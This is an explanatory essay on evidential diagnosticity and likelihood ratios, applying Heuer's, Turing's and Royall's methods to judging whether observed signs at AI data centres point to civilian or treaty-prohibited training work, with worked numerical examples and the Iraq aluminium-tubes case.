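# Diagnosticity of evidence: judging whether signs of AI activity point to civilian or prohibited work

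## What makes evidence diagnostic

Diagnosticity measures how much a piece of evidence helps to decide between stated hypotheses. Doctors use the idea when several illnesses could explain a symptom, and intelligence analysts use it when several intentions could explain a troop movement. Anyone enforcing an international agreement that permits some AI work and prohibits the rest would face the same problem. An analyst who sees a data centre, a purchase of chips, or a group of engineers who have stopped publishing must judge whether the work is prohibited or civilian. Here "civilian" covers everything the agreement permits, including any permitted defence work.

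Permitted and prohibited AI work can use the same chips, buildings and staff. Nuclear weapons programmes are easier to identify. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker said that a bomb requires enrichment facilities and leaves radiological signatures. The speaker contrasted this with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs as well as people across a wide variety of tasks, which needs computing power, electricity and expertise that dozens of facilities around the world already have.

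Mistakes could have serious consequences. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. His options include "kinetic attacks, meaning destroying things with missiles and bombs", which he calls the most dangerous choice (quoted in TechRadar, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*). He also wants Washington to work out what intelligence would justify such measures (Azernews, *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*). An editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times describes the data centres at risk of attack as civilian infrastructure.

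In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, and Iranian state media justified the strike on the Bahrain site by citing its role in US military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*.

### Heuer's definition

Intelligence analysts mostly know the concept of diagnosticity from Richards Heuer, whose *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for CIA colleagues between 1978 and 1986. In chapter 4, he defines it as the extent to which an item of evidence "helps the analyst determine the relative likelihood of alternative hypotheses".

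His example is a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness he has, because so many illnesses cause fever. The diagnostic value of the reading depends on which hypotheses are being compared. It is high for "ill or healthy" and low for "influenza or pneumonia". The same is true of finding a hall with 10 megawatts of power and cooling, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This helps a great deal in deciding whether the building is a data centre or a furniture warehouse, but it may be nearly useless for deciding whether the chips inside are training a permitted model or a prohibited one.

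Heuer gives a second example in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the chapter that sets out his procedure for rating evidence against several explanations at once. He imagines an analyst in 1993 asking whether Iraq will retaliate for the American bombing of its intelligence headquarters. Saddam Hussein's public statement on the matter is worthless to her, since he might promise restraint and then strike, or threaten and then do nothing. Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are worth something, because they are likelier if Iraq is planning an attack than if it is not. (Heuer made the evidence up for the exercise.)

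Heuer warns that evidence consistent with every hypothesis "may have no diagnostic value". Such evidence can still be diagnostic, because an observation can be possible under two hypotheses but fifty times as likely under one of them. Heuer recognized this and suggested that an analyst who wants more precision should ask, for each hypothesis, how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. She can then compare the probabilities.

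### The likelihood ratio and Bayes' rule

The comparison is a division. For a sign E, meaning any observable feature that someone offers as evidence:

likelihood ratio = P(E | prohibited) ÷ P(E | civilian)

The vertical bar means "given", so the top line is the probability of seeing the sign if the work is prohibited. A sign with a ratio above 1 supports the prohibited hypothesis, one with a ratio below 1 supports the civilian hypothesis, and one with a ratio of exactly 1 supports neither.

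Bayes' rule connects the ratio to belief. In its usual form, the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence is P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E). Write that line once for each hypothesis, divide one by the other, and P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, cancels out. What remains is the odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before the analyst considers the sign, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Odds of 1 to 9 mean that one case in ten is prohibited, a probability of 10%.

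Suppose she starts with a 10% chance that a site hosts prohibited work, then learns one more fact about the site. The frequencies below are invented.

| What she learns | Share of prohibited sites with the sign | Share of civilian sites with the sign | Likelihood ratio | Probability of prohibited work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards at the gate | 100% | 80% | 1.25 | 12% |
| A written order to hide a training run from inspectors | 25% | 0.5% | 50 | 85% |
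| Staff with machine-learning degrees | 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |

Counting sites gives the same answers. Of 2,000 such sites, 200 are prohibited and 1,800 are civilian. All 200 prohibited sites and 1,440 of the civilian ones have guards, so 200 of the 1,640 guarded sites, or 12%, are prohibited. The order to hide a run turns up at 50 prohibited sites and 9 civilian ones, so 50 of the 59 sites with that order, or 85%, are prohibited.

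Guards accompany prohibited work every single time in this example and are still almost no help. The written order is absent from three prohibited sites in four, yet it is the sign worth having. An analyst who asks only "would a violator do this?" will rank the two the wrong way round. (Absence works differently. On these figures an unguarded site cannot be prohibited at all, while a failure to find the written order only brings 10% down to about 8%.)

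### Weights that add

Multiplying many ratios is awkward, so it is easier to take their logarithms and add them. Alan Turing did this at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. I. J. Good, his statistical assistant there, later recorded the terms in a paper on "Bayes-Turing factors" that the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, released in 2011. Turing called the number that multiplies the odds the "factor in favour" of a hypothesis. Its logarithm is the weight of evidence. In base 10, the unit is the ban, and a tenth of a ban is a deciban, by analogy with the decibel.

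On this scale, even odds are zero and odds of 1 to 9 are about −9.5 decibans. The written order adds 17, bringing the total to about 7.5, or odds of between 5 and 6 to 1 in favour of prohibited work. The guards add 1. Good estimated that a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can register, so an analyst who feels that the guards "must mean something" is reacting to evidence near that limit. She would need about eighteen separate signs of that strength to match the written order.

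The weights of several signs can simply be added only if the signs are independent under each hypothesis. Whether the analyst assumes that the site is civilian or that it is prohibited, learning of one sign must not change how likely another is. Guards, a fence and cameras fail this test, because whoever orders one usually orders all of them. The general rule is to weigh the second sign given that the first is already known. Once the analyst has seen the fence, she would expect cameras under either hypothesis, so they add almost nothing.

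A large amount of evidence can therefore have little diagnostic value. Heuer cites similar findings from research on medical diagnosis. Doctors who described their method as thorough data collection were significantly less accurate than those who said they formed and tested hypotheses, and more thorough histories and examinations did not improve accuracy.

In a later survey, *Weight of Evidence*, I. J. Good called weight of evidence "almost as important as that of probability itself". The CIA article *A Theorem for Prediction* gave analysts the odds form as R = PL, where R is the revised odds, P the prior odds and L the likelihood ratio. Another CIA article, *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, describes strategic warning as a natural use, since an analyst watching for a surprise attack is already weighing the hypothesis that an attack is imminent against the hypothesis that it is not. Arms-control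 monitoring also weighs two hypotheses, that an activity is civilian and that it is prohibited.

### Consistent, favoured, probable

An analyst who reports that the evidence "points to a violation" may mean that it is consistent with a violation, that it favours a violation over a permitted explanation, or that a violation is probable. The guarded site shows how these claims differ. The guards are consistent with prohibited work, since every prohibited site in the example has them. They favour prohibited work over civilian work, but only by a factor of 1.25. Prohibited work at the site remains improbable, at 12%.

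Consistency is the easiest of these to establish and the least useful. Heuer points to the lists of early-warning indicators meant to reveal a coming attack. Many of these indicators also fit a government that is moving troops as a bluff to put pressure on a rival. An analyst who considers only an attack will grow more confident with each indicator they find.

The psychologist Peter Wason produced the same effect with numbers. He gave people the sequence 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind it by proposing other sequences, and he told them whether each one fit. The rule was any three ascending numbers. People who suspected "ascending even numbers" tended to propose more ascending even numbers, which fit, and only 6 of 29 people gave the right rule the first time they announced an answer. When other researchers repeated the experiment with 51 people, none gave the right rule on their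 first attempt. The sequences people tested fit both the rule they suspected and the true one, so the results could not show which was right.

Heuer advises analysts to look for evidence that refutes a hypothesis. Refutation is the extreme case of a ratio, in which the evidence has zero probability under the hypothesis, and multiplying by zero cancels any earlier support. But Heuer also cautions that intelligence evidence has only a probabilistic relation to the hypotheses, so an analyst can seldom eliminate one outright and can usually only call it unlikely. For example, the written order in the table still leaves nine innocent sites.

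Under the law of likelihood, an observation supports hypothesis A over hypothesis B if and only if it is more probable under A than under B, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong the support is. The philosopher Ian Hacking named the law in *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965), and the statistician Richard Royall based a whole approach on it in *Statistical Evidence* (1997). The law covers only comparisons, so it gives no meaning to the claim that evidence supports A when no alternative is specified. Most accusations take this form.

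Evidence can favour a hypothesis without making it probable. Royall used an example to answer readers who found the law of likelihood absurd on this account. Someone shuffles what looks like an ordinary pack of cards and turns over the ace of diamonds. That result was certain if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds, and had a probability of 1 in 52 if the pack is ordinary. The card therefore favours the trick pack by a factor of 52, but hardly anyone would now believe in the trick pack, because packs of that kind are so rare. Royall accepted both that the evidence strongly favours the trick pack and that the trick pack is still improbable.

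American courts require much less of evidence. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, which took effect in 1975, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable than it would be without the evidence. In "Modeling Relevance" (1977), the legal scholar Richard Lempert expressed this as a likelihood ratio for guilt against innocence, with evidence being relevant only when the ratio differs from 1. By that standard the guards at the gate are relevant, but so is nearly everything else about a suspicious site. An item's value to an assessment therefore depends on how far its ratio lies from 1, not merely on whether it is relevant.

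### Swapping the two probabilities

The most damaging error in this kind of reasoning is mistaking P(E | H), the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, for P(H | E), the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Lawyers call one version of this error the prosecutor's fallacy.

Turing gives an example in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime manuscript released long after his death. He supposes that one man in five dies of heart failure, and that two-thirds of those men die in bed, compared with a quarter of men who die from other causes. (He calls his facts "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate".) If a man died in bed, how likely is it that heart failure killed him?

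Of fifteen men, three die of heart failure, two of them in bed, and twelve die of something else, three of them in bed. Two of the five who died in bed had heart failure, so the probability that a man who died in bed had heart failure is 2/5. A careless reader who remembers that two-thirds of heart-failure deaths happen in bed will badly overestimate this probability as 2/3. In the odds form, which Turing calls the factor principle, the prior odds of heart failure are 1 to 4, the factor is 2/3 divided by 1/4, or 8/3, and the posterior odds are 2 to 3.

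The gap between the two probabilities widens as the hypothesis becomes rarer. In the table, P(guards | prohibited) is 100% and P(prohibited | guards) is 12%. The second probability also depends on how many innocent buildings have guards and on how common prohibited projects are. So even if a government would certainly guard a prohibited project, it doesn't follow that a guarded building almost certainly houses one, although that inference sounds reasonable.

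### Whether the ratio can stand without a prior

Statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether an analyst needs to report more than the likelihood ratio. One camp, whose clearest advocate is Royall, holds that she does not. Royall separates three questions: how to interpret the data as evidence, what to believe, and what to do. He uses the ratio to answer the first and brings in priors only for the other two.

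His reason is that priors are personal, or at least disputed, while two people who accept the same probabilities for the evidence must agree on the ratio. This appeals to governments that distrust each other. If a suspicious government puts the odds of a violation at even before the written order turns up, and a trusting one puts them at 1 to 99, a ratio of 50 takes the first to 98% and the second to 34%. They will still disagree about the site, but they can agree on how strong the order is as evidence and go on to argue about their priors.

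Royall also gives a limit on how often evidence misleads. If the civilian hypothesis is true, and the analyst is right about how probable the possible evidence is under it, the chance of seeing evidence that favours the prohibited hypothesis by a factor of *k* or more is at most 1 in *k*. Strongly misleading evidence is therefore uncommon, whatever anyone's priors are.

The CIA tried a similar division of labour. Once the starting estimate of P was in place, participating analysts judged only L, the likelihood ratio for each new item, according to a summary by Leets (2017). There is also a psychological argument for this method. The psychologist Ward Edwards found that people who drew coloured poker chips from a bag of unknown mix, and stated the odds after successive draws, moved their odds much less than Bayes' rule required. If people are bad at combining evidence, it makes sense to ask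 them for the separate ratios and combine those arithmetically.

Bayesians reply that a likelihood ratio is not enough to act on. A government deciding whether to demand an inspection, or take more drastic action, needs to know how probable a violation is, and a ratio of 50 is compatible with almost any probability. Royall's guarantee limits false alarms to 1 in 50, but that still allows up to 36 among 1,800 innocent sites. If only two or three sites in the world are breaking the rule, most of the alarms will be false. If the report doesn't state a prior probability, the reader will supply one, probably without noticing. Bayesians who follow Turing accept a rough prior. In his manuscript, Turing admits that the reasoning behind one such number is so vague that people usually just declare it to be 1 in 5,000,000 without explanation.

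Their other objection is more fundamental because it concerns the likelihood ratio itself. Royall's law applies straightforwardly when each hypothesis fixes a definite probability for the evidence. The civilian hypothesis doesn't, because it covers several permitted explanations, and the probability of a sign under it is an average that depends on how common each explanation is. Suppose that classified contracts appear at 60% of prohibited sites, 60% of permitted defence sites and 5% of commercial sites. If a tenth of civilian sites do defence work, the contracts appear at 10.5% of civilian sites overall and the likelihood ratio is 5.7. If half of them do, the contracts appear at 32.5% and the ratio falls to 1.8. The contracts are just as frequent within each kind of site in both cases, so the ratio falls only because the mix of civilian sites has changed, and that mix is a matter of prior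 probability.

This second objection seems decisive for disputes over AI activity. Royall is right that the strength of evidence differs from the probability of a violation, and that an assessment should state the two separately. But a single likelihood ratio for prohibited over civilian work already depends on priors, so an analyst who wants to keep priors out has to give a separate ratio against each permitted explanation. In this example, the ratio is 1 against permitted defence work and 12 against commercial work.

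## Setting out the hypotheses to compare

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, and "the work is prohibited" is too vague to be one of them until the analyst names the rule that prohibits it. Without the rule, she cannot say what a violation would involve, and so cannot estimate how often one would produce the sign she observed.

### No binding limit yet

No binding international limit on AI development appears to be in force as of December 2026. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

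The Council of Europe has a binding AI treaty open for signature, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, and by September only the European Union had ratified it, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio (*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb*, 2026). The treaty takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, so it cannot enter into force before January 2027.

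Governments have also discussed limits on military AI. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with a plan to work on a possible accord until 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from their talks includes this. Under a treaty on either subject, an analyst would look for weapons that choose their own targets, or for decisions that commanders had handed to a machine, and the size of a data centre would be very little help in finding them.

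### One training run under four proposals

Several researchers have proposed limits on the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full draft treaty. To stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, the treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

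*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the draft with three more proposals from 2025, which set different thresholds. It reports that Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, while Miotti and colleagues, and separately Aguirre, would ban them above 10²⁷ FLOP and require a licence from 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Size of a new training run | Ban above 10²⁴, approval above 10²² | Ban above 10²⁵ | Ban above 10²⁷, licence above 10²⁵ |
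|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval | Permitted | Permitted |
| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (as for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3) | Prohibited | Permitted | Permitted |
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited | Needs a licence |
| 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The choice of rule changes what a sign means. If a hall with 10,000 H100 chips runs at half its rated speed, or about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, it reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days, 10²⁵ in a little over three weeks and 10²⁷ in more than six years.

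Suppose the analyst learns that the hall spent ten days on a single training run, using about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is four times the draft treaty's limit, so the run would be lawful only with a special authorisation. Under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the run would be lawful without one. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the hall's modest size is evidence against a violation, because the hall would need years to reach the limit on its own.

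Even within the draft treaty, the limit depends on the kind of training. Scher and colleagues set a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model because they want to prevent large modifications to the many powerful models that are already public. A run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP is therefore prohibited if it modifies an existing model but permissible with approval if it trains a new one from scratch, although both runs could use the same chips and the same amount of electricity.

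The head of the treaty's technical body could also change the limits immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would last thirty days unless the United States and China approved it for longer. The hypothesis that the work is prohibited therefore needs to state both the numerical limit and the date on which it applied.

### Capability, activity and intent

A rule can concern what an AI system is able to do, what its developers did, or what they were trying to achieve. An assessor needs different evidence for each.

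Article I of the draft treaty forbids states to develop superintelligence or seek to develop it, and Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An assessor would have to reach a judgment before there was proof that a system could do this. Scher and colleagues would prefer to base limits on training on the finished system's capabilities, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training, so they use the amount of computation as a proxy.

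The treaty also presumes intent: AI development that breaks the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The assessor therefore has to prove the size of the run and the lack of authorisation, but not what the developers wanted. A hospital group that trains a diagnostic model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and no authorisation has broken the treaty, however good its intentions. A company that openly wants superintelligence but trains only tiny models is within the training limits, and an assessor would have to prove intent to accuse it of "seeking to develop" superintelligence under Article I.

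The lack of authorisation is easy to overlook. The technical body could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considers safe, including runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Satellite images and power readings might show that a run was large, but they could not show whether it was exempt.

Intent also matters in the draft's rules on small groups of chips. An owner may keep fewer than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, but may not rotate them among sites "to defeat monitoring". Moving chips between buildings looks much the same whether the owner is evading inspectors or relocating an office, so the analyst would need evidence of purpose, such as internal messages or a pattern of moves just before inspections.

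Scher and colleagues cite older treaties that show the same contrast. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, so an assessor needed to estimate the size of an explosion. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so an assessor who finds a laser that can blind people still has to show that its designers intended that effect.

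A rule could instead set a maximum score on a test of dangerous capabilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses this example alongside limits on training operations. To prove a violation, the assessor would need to test the model, and photographs of the building would be nearly useless. Baker and colleagues also caution that verifying compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves its policy aim. A training run above 10²⁴ FLOP might produce a harmless model, and a smaller run might produce a dangerous one. An assessment should therefore treat "they broke the limit" and "they are building something dangerous" as separate hypotheses and give odds for each.

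### What "civilian" contains

The civilian hypothesis combines several possibilities, as the example of classified contracts showed. A site may run finished models for paying customers (commercial inference), train new models for sale (commercial training), do defence work that the rule permits, or do something else, such as weather forecasting.

Suppose the sign is an operator's refusal to say what its chips are doing. The figures here are invented and leave out the rarer explanations. If the work is prohibited, the probability of a refusal is 0.9.

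| Permitted explanation | Share of permitted sites | Probability of the sign | Share × probability | Likelihood ratio, prohibited over this explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial inference | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 3 |
| Commercial training | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 1.5 |
| Permitted defence work | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1 |
| All permitted work | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2 |

The probability of the refusal under all permitted work is the sum of the three products, 0.45. Dividing 0.9 by 0.45 gives a ratio of 2. That ratio is right for comparing prohibited work with permitted work as a whole, but the refusal is fair evidence against commercial inference and no evidence against permitted defence work.

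The relative probabilities of the permitted explanations change as evidence comes in. After the analyst sees the refusal, the remaining permitted possibilities are 40% commercial inference, 40% commercial training and 20% defence work. Suppose she then finds a second sign with the same probabilities, independent of the first within each kind of site. Its probability under the civilian hypothesis is now 0.54, so its ratio is only 1.67. The two signs together therefore have a ratio of 3.3, rather than the 4 she would get by multiplying 2 by 2.

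If she keeps collecting signs like these, the combined ratio approaches 10 but never reaches it. Each new sign makes commercial work less likely, until almost the only permitted explanation left is defence work, which produces these signs as often as prohibited work does. The limit is 10 because defence work accounts for a tenth of the permitted sites. An analyst who began with a 1% probability of prohibited work could collect a hundred such signs and never get above about 9%. To go higher, she needs signs that permitted defence work seldom produces.

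Whether defence work counts as permitted depends on the rule. The draft treaty's training limits apply to both governments and companies, so a defence ministry could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without needing permission. Under a treaty that banned certain military uses of AI, the same model might be prohibited.

### How much detail to put in the evidence

The weight of evidence also depends on how the analyst describes it. The dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes before the 2003 war is a well-known example. In 2001, American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA judged that Iraq probably wanted them for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Analysts at the US Department of Energy thought they were for conventional rockets.

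The description "high-strength aluminium tubes" fits both explanations. But the order also specified the alloy (7075-T6), an outer diameter of 81 mm, walls 3.3 mm thick, a length of 900 mm and an anodised surface (a protective oxide coating).

These details favoured the rocket hypothesis. Iraq had made large numbers of 81 mm rockets since the 1980s, according to a declassified US document held by the National Security Archive at George Washington University. When international nuclear inspectors visited in 1996, the Iraqis had more than 66,000 tubes of the same alloy and dimensions.

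The Energy Department also found that the tubes' walls were three times too thick for a good centrifuge and the diameter too small, according to extracts in Leading to War, a compilation of pre-war claims. The department considered the tubes' anodised coating inconsistent with use in a centrifuge, whereas rocket makers commonly anodise tubes to protect them from corrosion in outdoor storage. Energy Department experts also checked Gernot Zippe's centrifuge designs, consulted Zippe and found that the tubes' dimensions did not match his design from the 1950s, contrary to the CIA's claim.

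The likelihood ratio can depend heavily on how precisely the evidence is described. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of centrifuge programmes and 80% of rocket programmes would order high-strength aluminium tubes. The ratio is then 1. But if only 1% of centrifuge programmes and 40% of rocket programmes like Iraq's would order tubes with exactly these dimensions and this coating, the same order has a ratio of 40 in favour of rockets. Adding detail lowers the probability under both hypotheses, but far more under the centrifuge hypothesis.

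Selected details can mislead, however. According to another document in the National Security Archive, dated 30 November 2001, a rocket launch tube does not need such tight manufacturing tolerances. If the analyst describes the order as "tubes made to unusually tight tolerances", it therefore seems to favour centrifuges. But even if the document is correct, this counts only against launch tubes. "Conventional rocketry" was a composite hypothesis too. It also included rocket motors, and the declassified document on Iraq's earlier rockets matches the tubes' dimensions to those. The analyst should put every detail she knows, including the awkward ones, into a single description and ask how probable the whole is under each hypothesis.

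A US Senate inquiry later concluded that the information available to the intelligence agencies had pointed to rockets. Postwar investigators found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its capacity to make nuclear weapons after 1991, according to the report on GovInfo of the US commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction.

The tubes also show why the analyst has to name the rule. UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing tubes of this alloy wider than 75 mm, because they could have nuclear uses. The 81 mm tubes were therefore banned even if all of them were for rockets. To show that Iraq was trying to break the import rule, an analyst needed only the alloy and the diameter. The wall thickness, coating and earlier stockpile mattered because governments were asking a different question, whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

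For an AI site, "a large order of chips" is about as vague a description as "high-strength tubes". The analyst should add what she knows about the type of chip, the network equipment that came with the order and the work the buyer declared.

### Testing the set of hypotheses

The hypotheses must be mutually exclusive. "Commercial" and "prohibited" are not, because a company could serve customers with most of its chips and use the rest for an illegal training run. Hypotheses based on the rule itself avoid this problem. For example, the statement "Between March and June, this site took part in an unauthorised training run above 10²⁴ FLOP" is either true or false. A site that mixes legal and illegal work then counts as prohibited, because one illegal run is enough. Proof of ordinary commercial inference is therefore only weak evidence of innocence, since a violator might be doing that too.

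The set should also include every explanation that could change the answer. In the example of the operator who refuses to talk, an analyst who considers only one permitted explanation, commercial inference, will use a ratio of 3 when the correct figure is 2. Starting from 10%, she will arrive at 25% instead of 18%.

She cannot list every explanation, but the stronger the conclusion she wants to draw, the more complete her list must be. Suppose she has overlooked a permitted explanation that covers one permitted site in a hundred and predicts all the signs as well as prohibited work does. By the same reasoning as for defence work, the true ratio cannot exceed 100, even if she calculates a higher one. To report a ratio of 1,000, she has to consider explanations that cover as little as one permitted site in a thousand.

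Each hypothesis must be specific enough to predict what the analyst would observe. "Iraq is making more of its 81 mm rockets" predicted the alloy, diameter and length of the tubes, while "Iraq has some conventional use for them" predicted almost nothing. "A secret AI project" is just as vague. The way Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement suggests better hypotheses. A violator might misuse chips in a monitored facility, divert new chips before they reach one, or use existing chips that inspectors have never found. The first should leave discrepancies between declared and actual work, the second should leave gaps in shipping records, and the third should leave an undeclared building that uses a lot of electricity. The hypothesis of prohibited work therefore also combines several narrower ones, and the analyst needs to estimate how likely each route is relative to the others.

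Finally, she should write the hypotheses down before she weighs the evidence. Otherwise she can tailor one to fit whatever she finds. In Royall's example, a player draws the ace of diamonds and suspects a trick pack made up entirely of aces of diamonds. If he had drawn the seven of clubs, he would have suspected a pack of sevens of clubs instead. Before the draw, he had no reason to prefer any of the 52 possible trick packs. The probability of drawing the ace of diamonds from a trick pack of unknown type is therefore 1 in 52, the same as from an ordinary pack, so the card is no evidence of trickery.

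An analyst makes the player's mistake when she studies a site's oddities and then imagines a secret programme that would explain them all. When the evidence does suggest an explanation that nobody had considered, she should add it to the set of hypotheses with the probability she would have given it before seeing the evidence, and then weigh all the evidence again.

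## Estimating how likely a sign is under each hypothesis

Once the hypotheses are written down, the analyst needs to estimate how often each sign appears when the work is prohibited and how often it appears when the work is civilian. The civilian rate is much easier to find, because civilian AI projects are numerous and a patient researcher could count how many have guards, classified contracts or a private power supply. There are no confirmed prohibited projects to count, because no binding limit on AI development appears to be in force. The first confirmed breach might come years after a treaty takes effect.

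She can therefore measure the denominator of the likelihood ratio, but she has to support her estimate of the numerator with argument. The denominator alone still limits how large the ratio can be, because the numerator is a probability and can't exceed 1.

### What civilian cases settle on their own

Write *f* for the fraction of civilian cases that show the sign. No probability can exceed 1, so the top of the ratio cannot either:

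likelihood ratio = P(E | prohibited) ÷ *f* ≤ 1 ÷ *f*

A sign that appears at 80% of civilian sites has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.25, even if every violator displays it.

| Share of civilian sites with the sign | Highest possible ratio | Highest probability of prohibited work, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 12% |
| 50% | 2 | 18% |
| 10% | 10 | 53% |
| 2% | 50 | 85% |

Schweitzer gives an example of this ceiling in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, which describes how the CIA's Office of Political Research rated news from the Middle East in the 1970s. In his example, the Israeli finance minister has said on the radio that the country's economy is one of war and scarcity. An analyst puts the chance of such a statement at 0.99 if Israel is planning a major offensive against Syria within thirty days, and at 0.8 if it is not. The ratio is 1.24, which raises the probability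 of an offensive from 10% to 12%. With the second estimate at 0.8, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.25, whatever the first estimate was.

It therefore helps to count the civilian cases first, because many signs can be ruled out before anyone speculates about how a violator would behave.

A small *f* allows a high ratio but doesn't guarantee one. Perhaps 2% of civilian data centres have green roofs, but if 2% of prohibited ones do too, the ratio is 1. The ceiling also applies to missing signs, with 1 − *f* in place of *f*. If 95% of civilian sites have paying customers and this one has none, the ratio for that absence could be as high as 20.

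A combination of signs has its own ceiling on the likelihood ratio, set by how often the signs appear together at civilian sites. Suppose three signs each appear at half of civilian sites. If they are independent there, all three appear together at one site in eight, and the ceiling is 8. If they always appear together, they do so at half the sites, and the ceiling is 2. Counting the civilian sites that have all three gives the ceiling without assuming independence.

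### Counting known cases

Counting how often a sign appears works best when there are known cases under both hypotheses. Schweitzer describes an earlier use of Bayes' rule to identify military units in photographs. A group of ten tanks might have a 90% chance of appearing if the unit is a motorised rifle battalion and a 10% chance if it is infantry, a ratio of 9. Analysts started with informed guesses at these frequencies and later added a study of units whose identity they knew. An analyst of AI sites can study known cases only for civilian work.

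Her main difficulty is choosing the reference class, the set of known cases in which she counts how often the sign appears. Pope and Jøsang (2005), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, repeat an example from two researchers at the MITRE Corporation. Someone detects krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and concludes that the country probably has a uranium enrichment programme. But companies also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, and this country has oil pipelines, so the gas might well be there even without an enrichment programme.

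Suppose, with invented figures, that krypton turns up in 5% of all countries without an enrichment programme but in 50% of oil producers without one. The ratio can be at most 20 if the analyst counts among all countries, and at most 2 if she counts among oil producers. The second figure is the right one because she already knew the country produced oil when she heard about the krypton. Similarly, she should compare a state-backed laboratory with other state-backed laboratories rather than with all data centres. But each time she narrows the comparison group, she has fewer cases to count, and eventually the group is too small to be useful.

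The civilian sites that are easiest to count may be unusual. A company that lets researchers study its buildings is probably more open than average, so a count based on such companies will understate how often innocent operators keep secrets. That makes *f* too low and the ratio too high.

Undetected violators in the civilian sample have the opposite effect, which matters most for rare signs. If a sign appears at 0.5% of truly civilian sites, its ceiling is 200. If 1% of the supposedly civilian sites are violators that all show the sign, the measured rate rises to about 1.5% and the ceiling falls to about 67.

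### Borrowing from other secret programmes

For prohibited AI work, the nearest substitutes are secret weapons programmes. Analysts already borrow between fields in this way. In *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, Renda, Kim and colleagues adapt a list of signs and concealment methods, compiled for chemical and biological weapons, for use with nuclear ones. The list includes security features, purchases of special equipment and patterns in material purchases.

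Some of this should carry over to AI, because buying restricted chips in secret poses similar problems to buying centrifuge parts in secret. The physical signs carry over poorly, because a training run does not release telltale substances the way a weapons plant may.

The historical record also over-represents programmes that failed to stay secret. Imagine twenty secret programmes, ten of which bought through front companies. Investigators uncover eight of those ten, because the front companies exposed them, but only two of the other ten. A historian who studies the ten known cases will report that 80% of secret programmes use front companies, when the true figure is 50%. This error inflates the likelihood ratio by a factor of 1.6. It is largest for the signs that investigators rely on most, because programmes that show those signs are more likely to be discovered.

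### Reasoning from what the work requires

Physical reasoning can give the numerator of the likelihood ratio, the probability of the sign if the work is prohibited, without any past cases. A training run above a given size needs a minimum amount of computation, and therefore of electricity, so the probability that a violator conducting such a run uses at least that much is 1. But a permitted run of similar size needs just as much, so a sign that any large project must show is likely to do little to distinguish prohibited work from permitted work.

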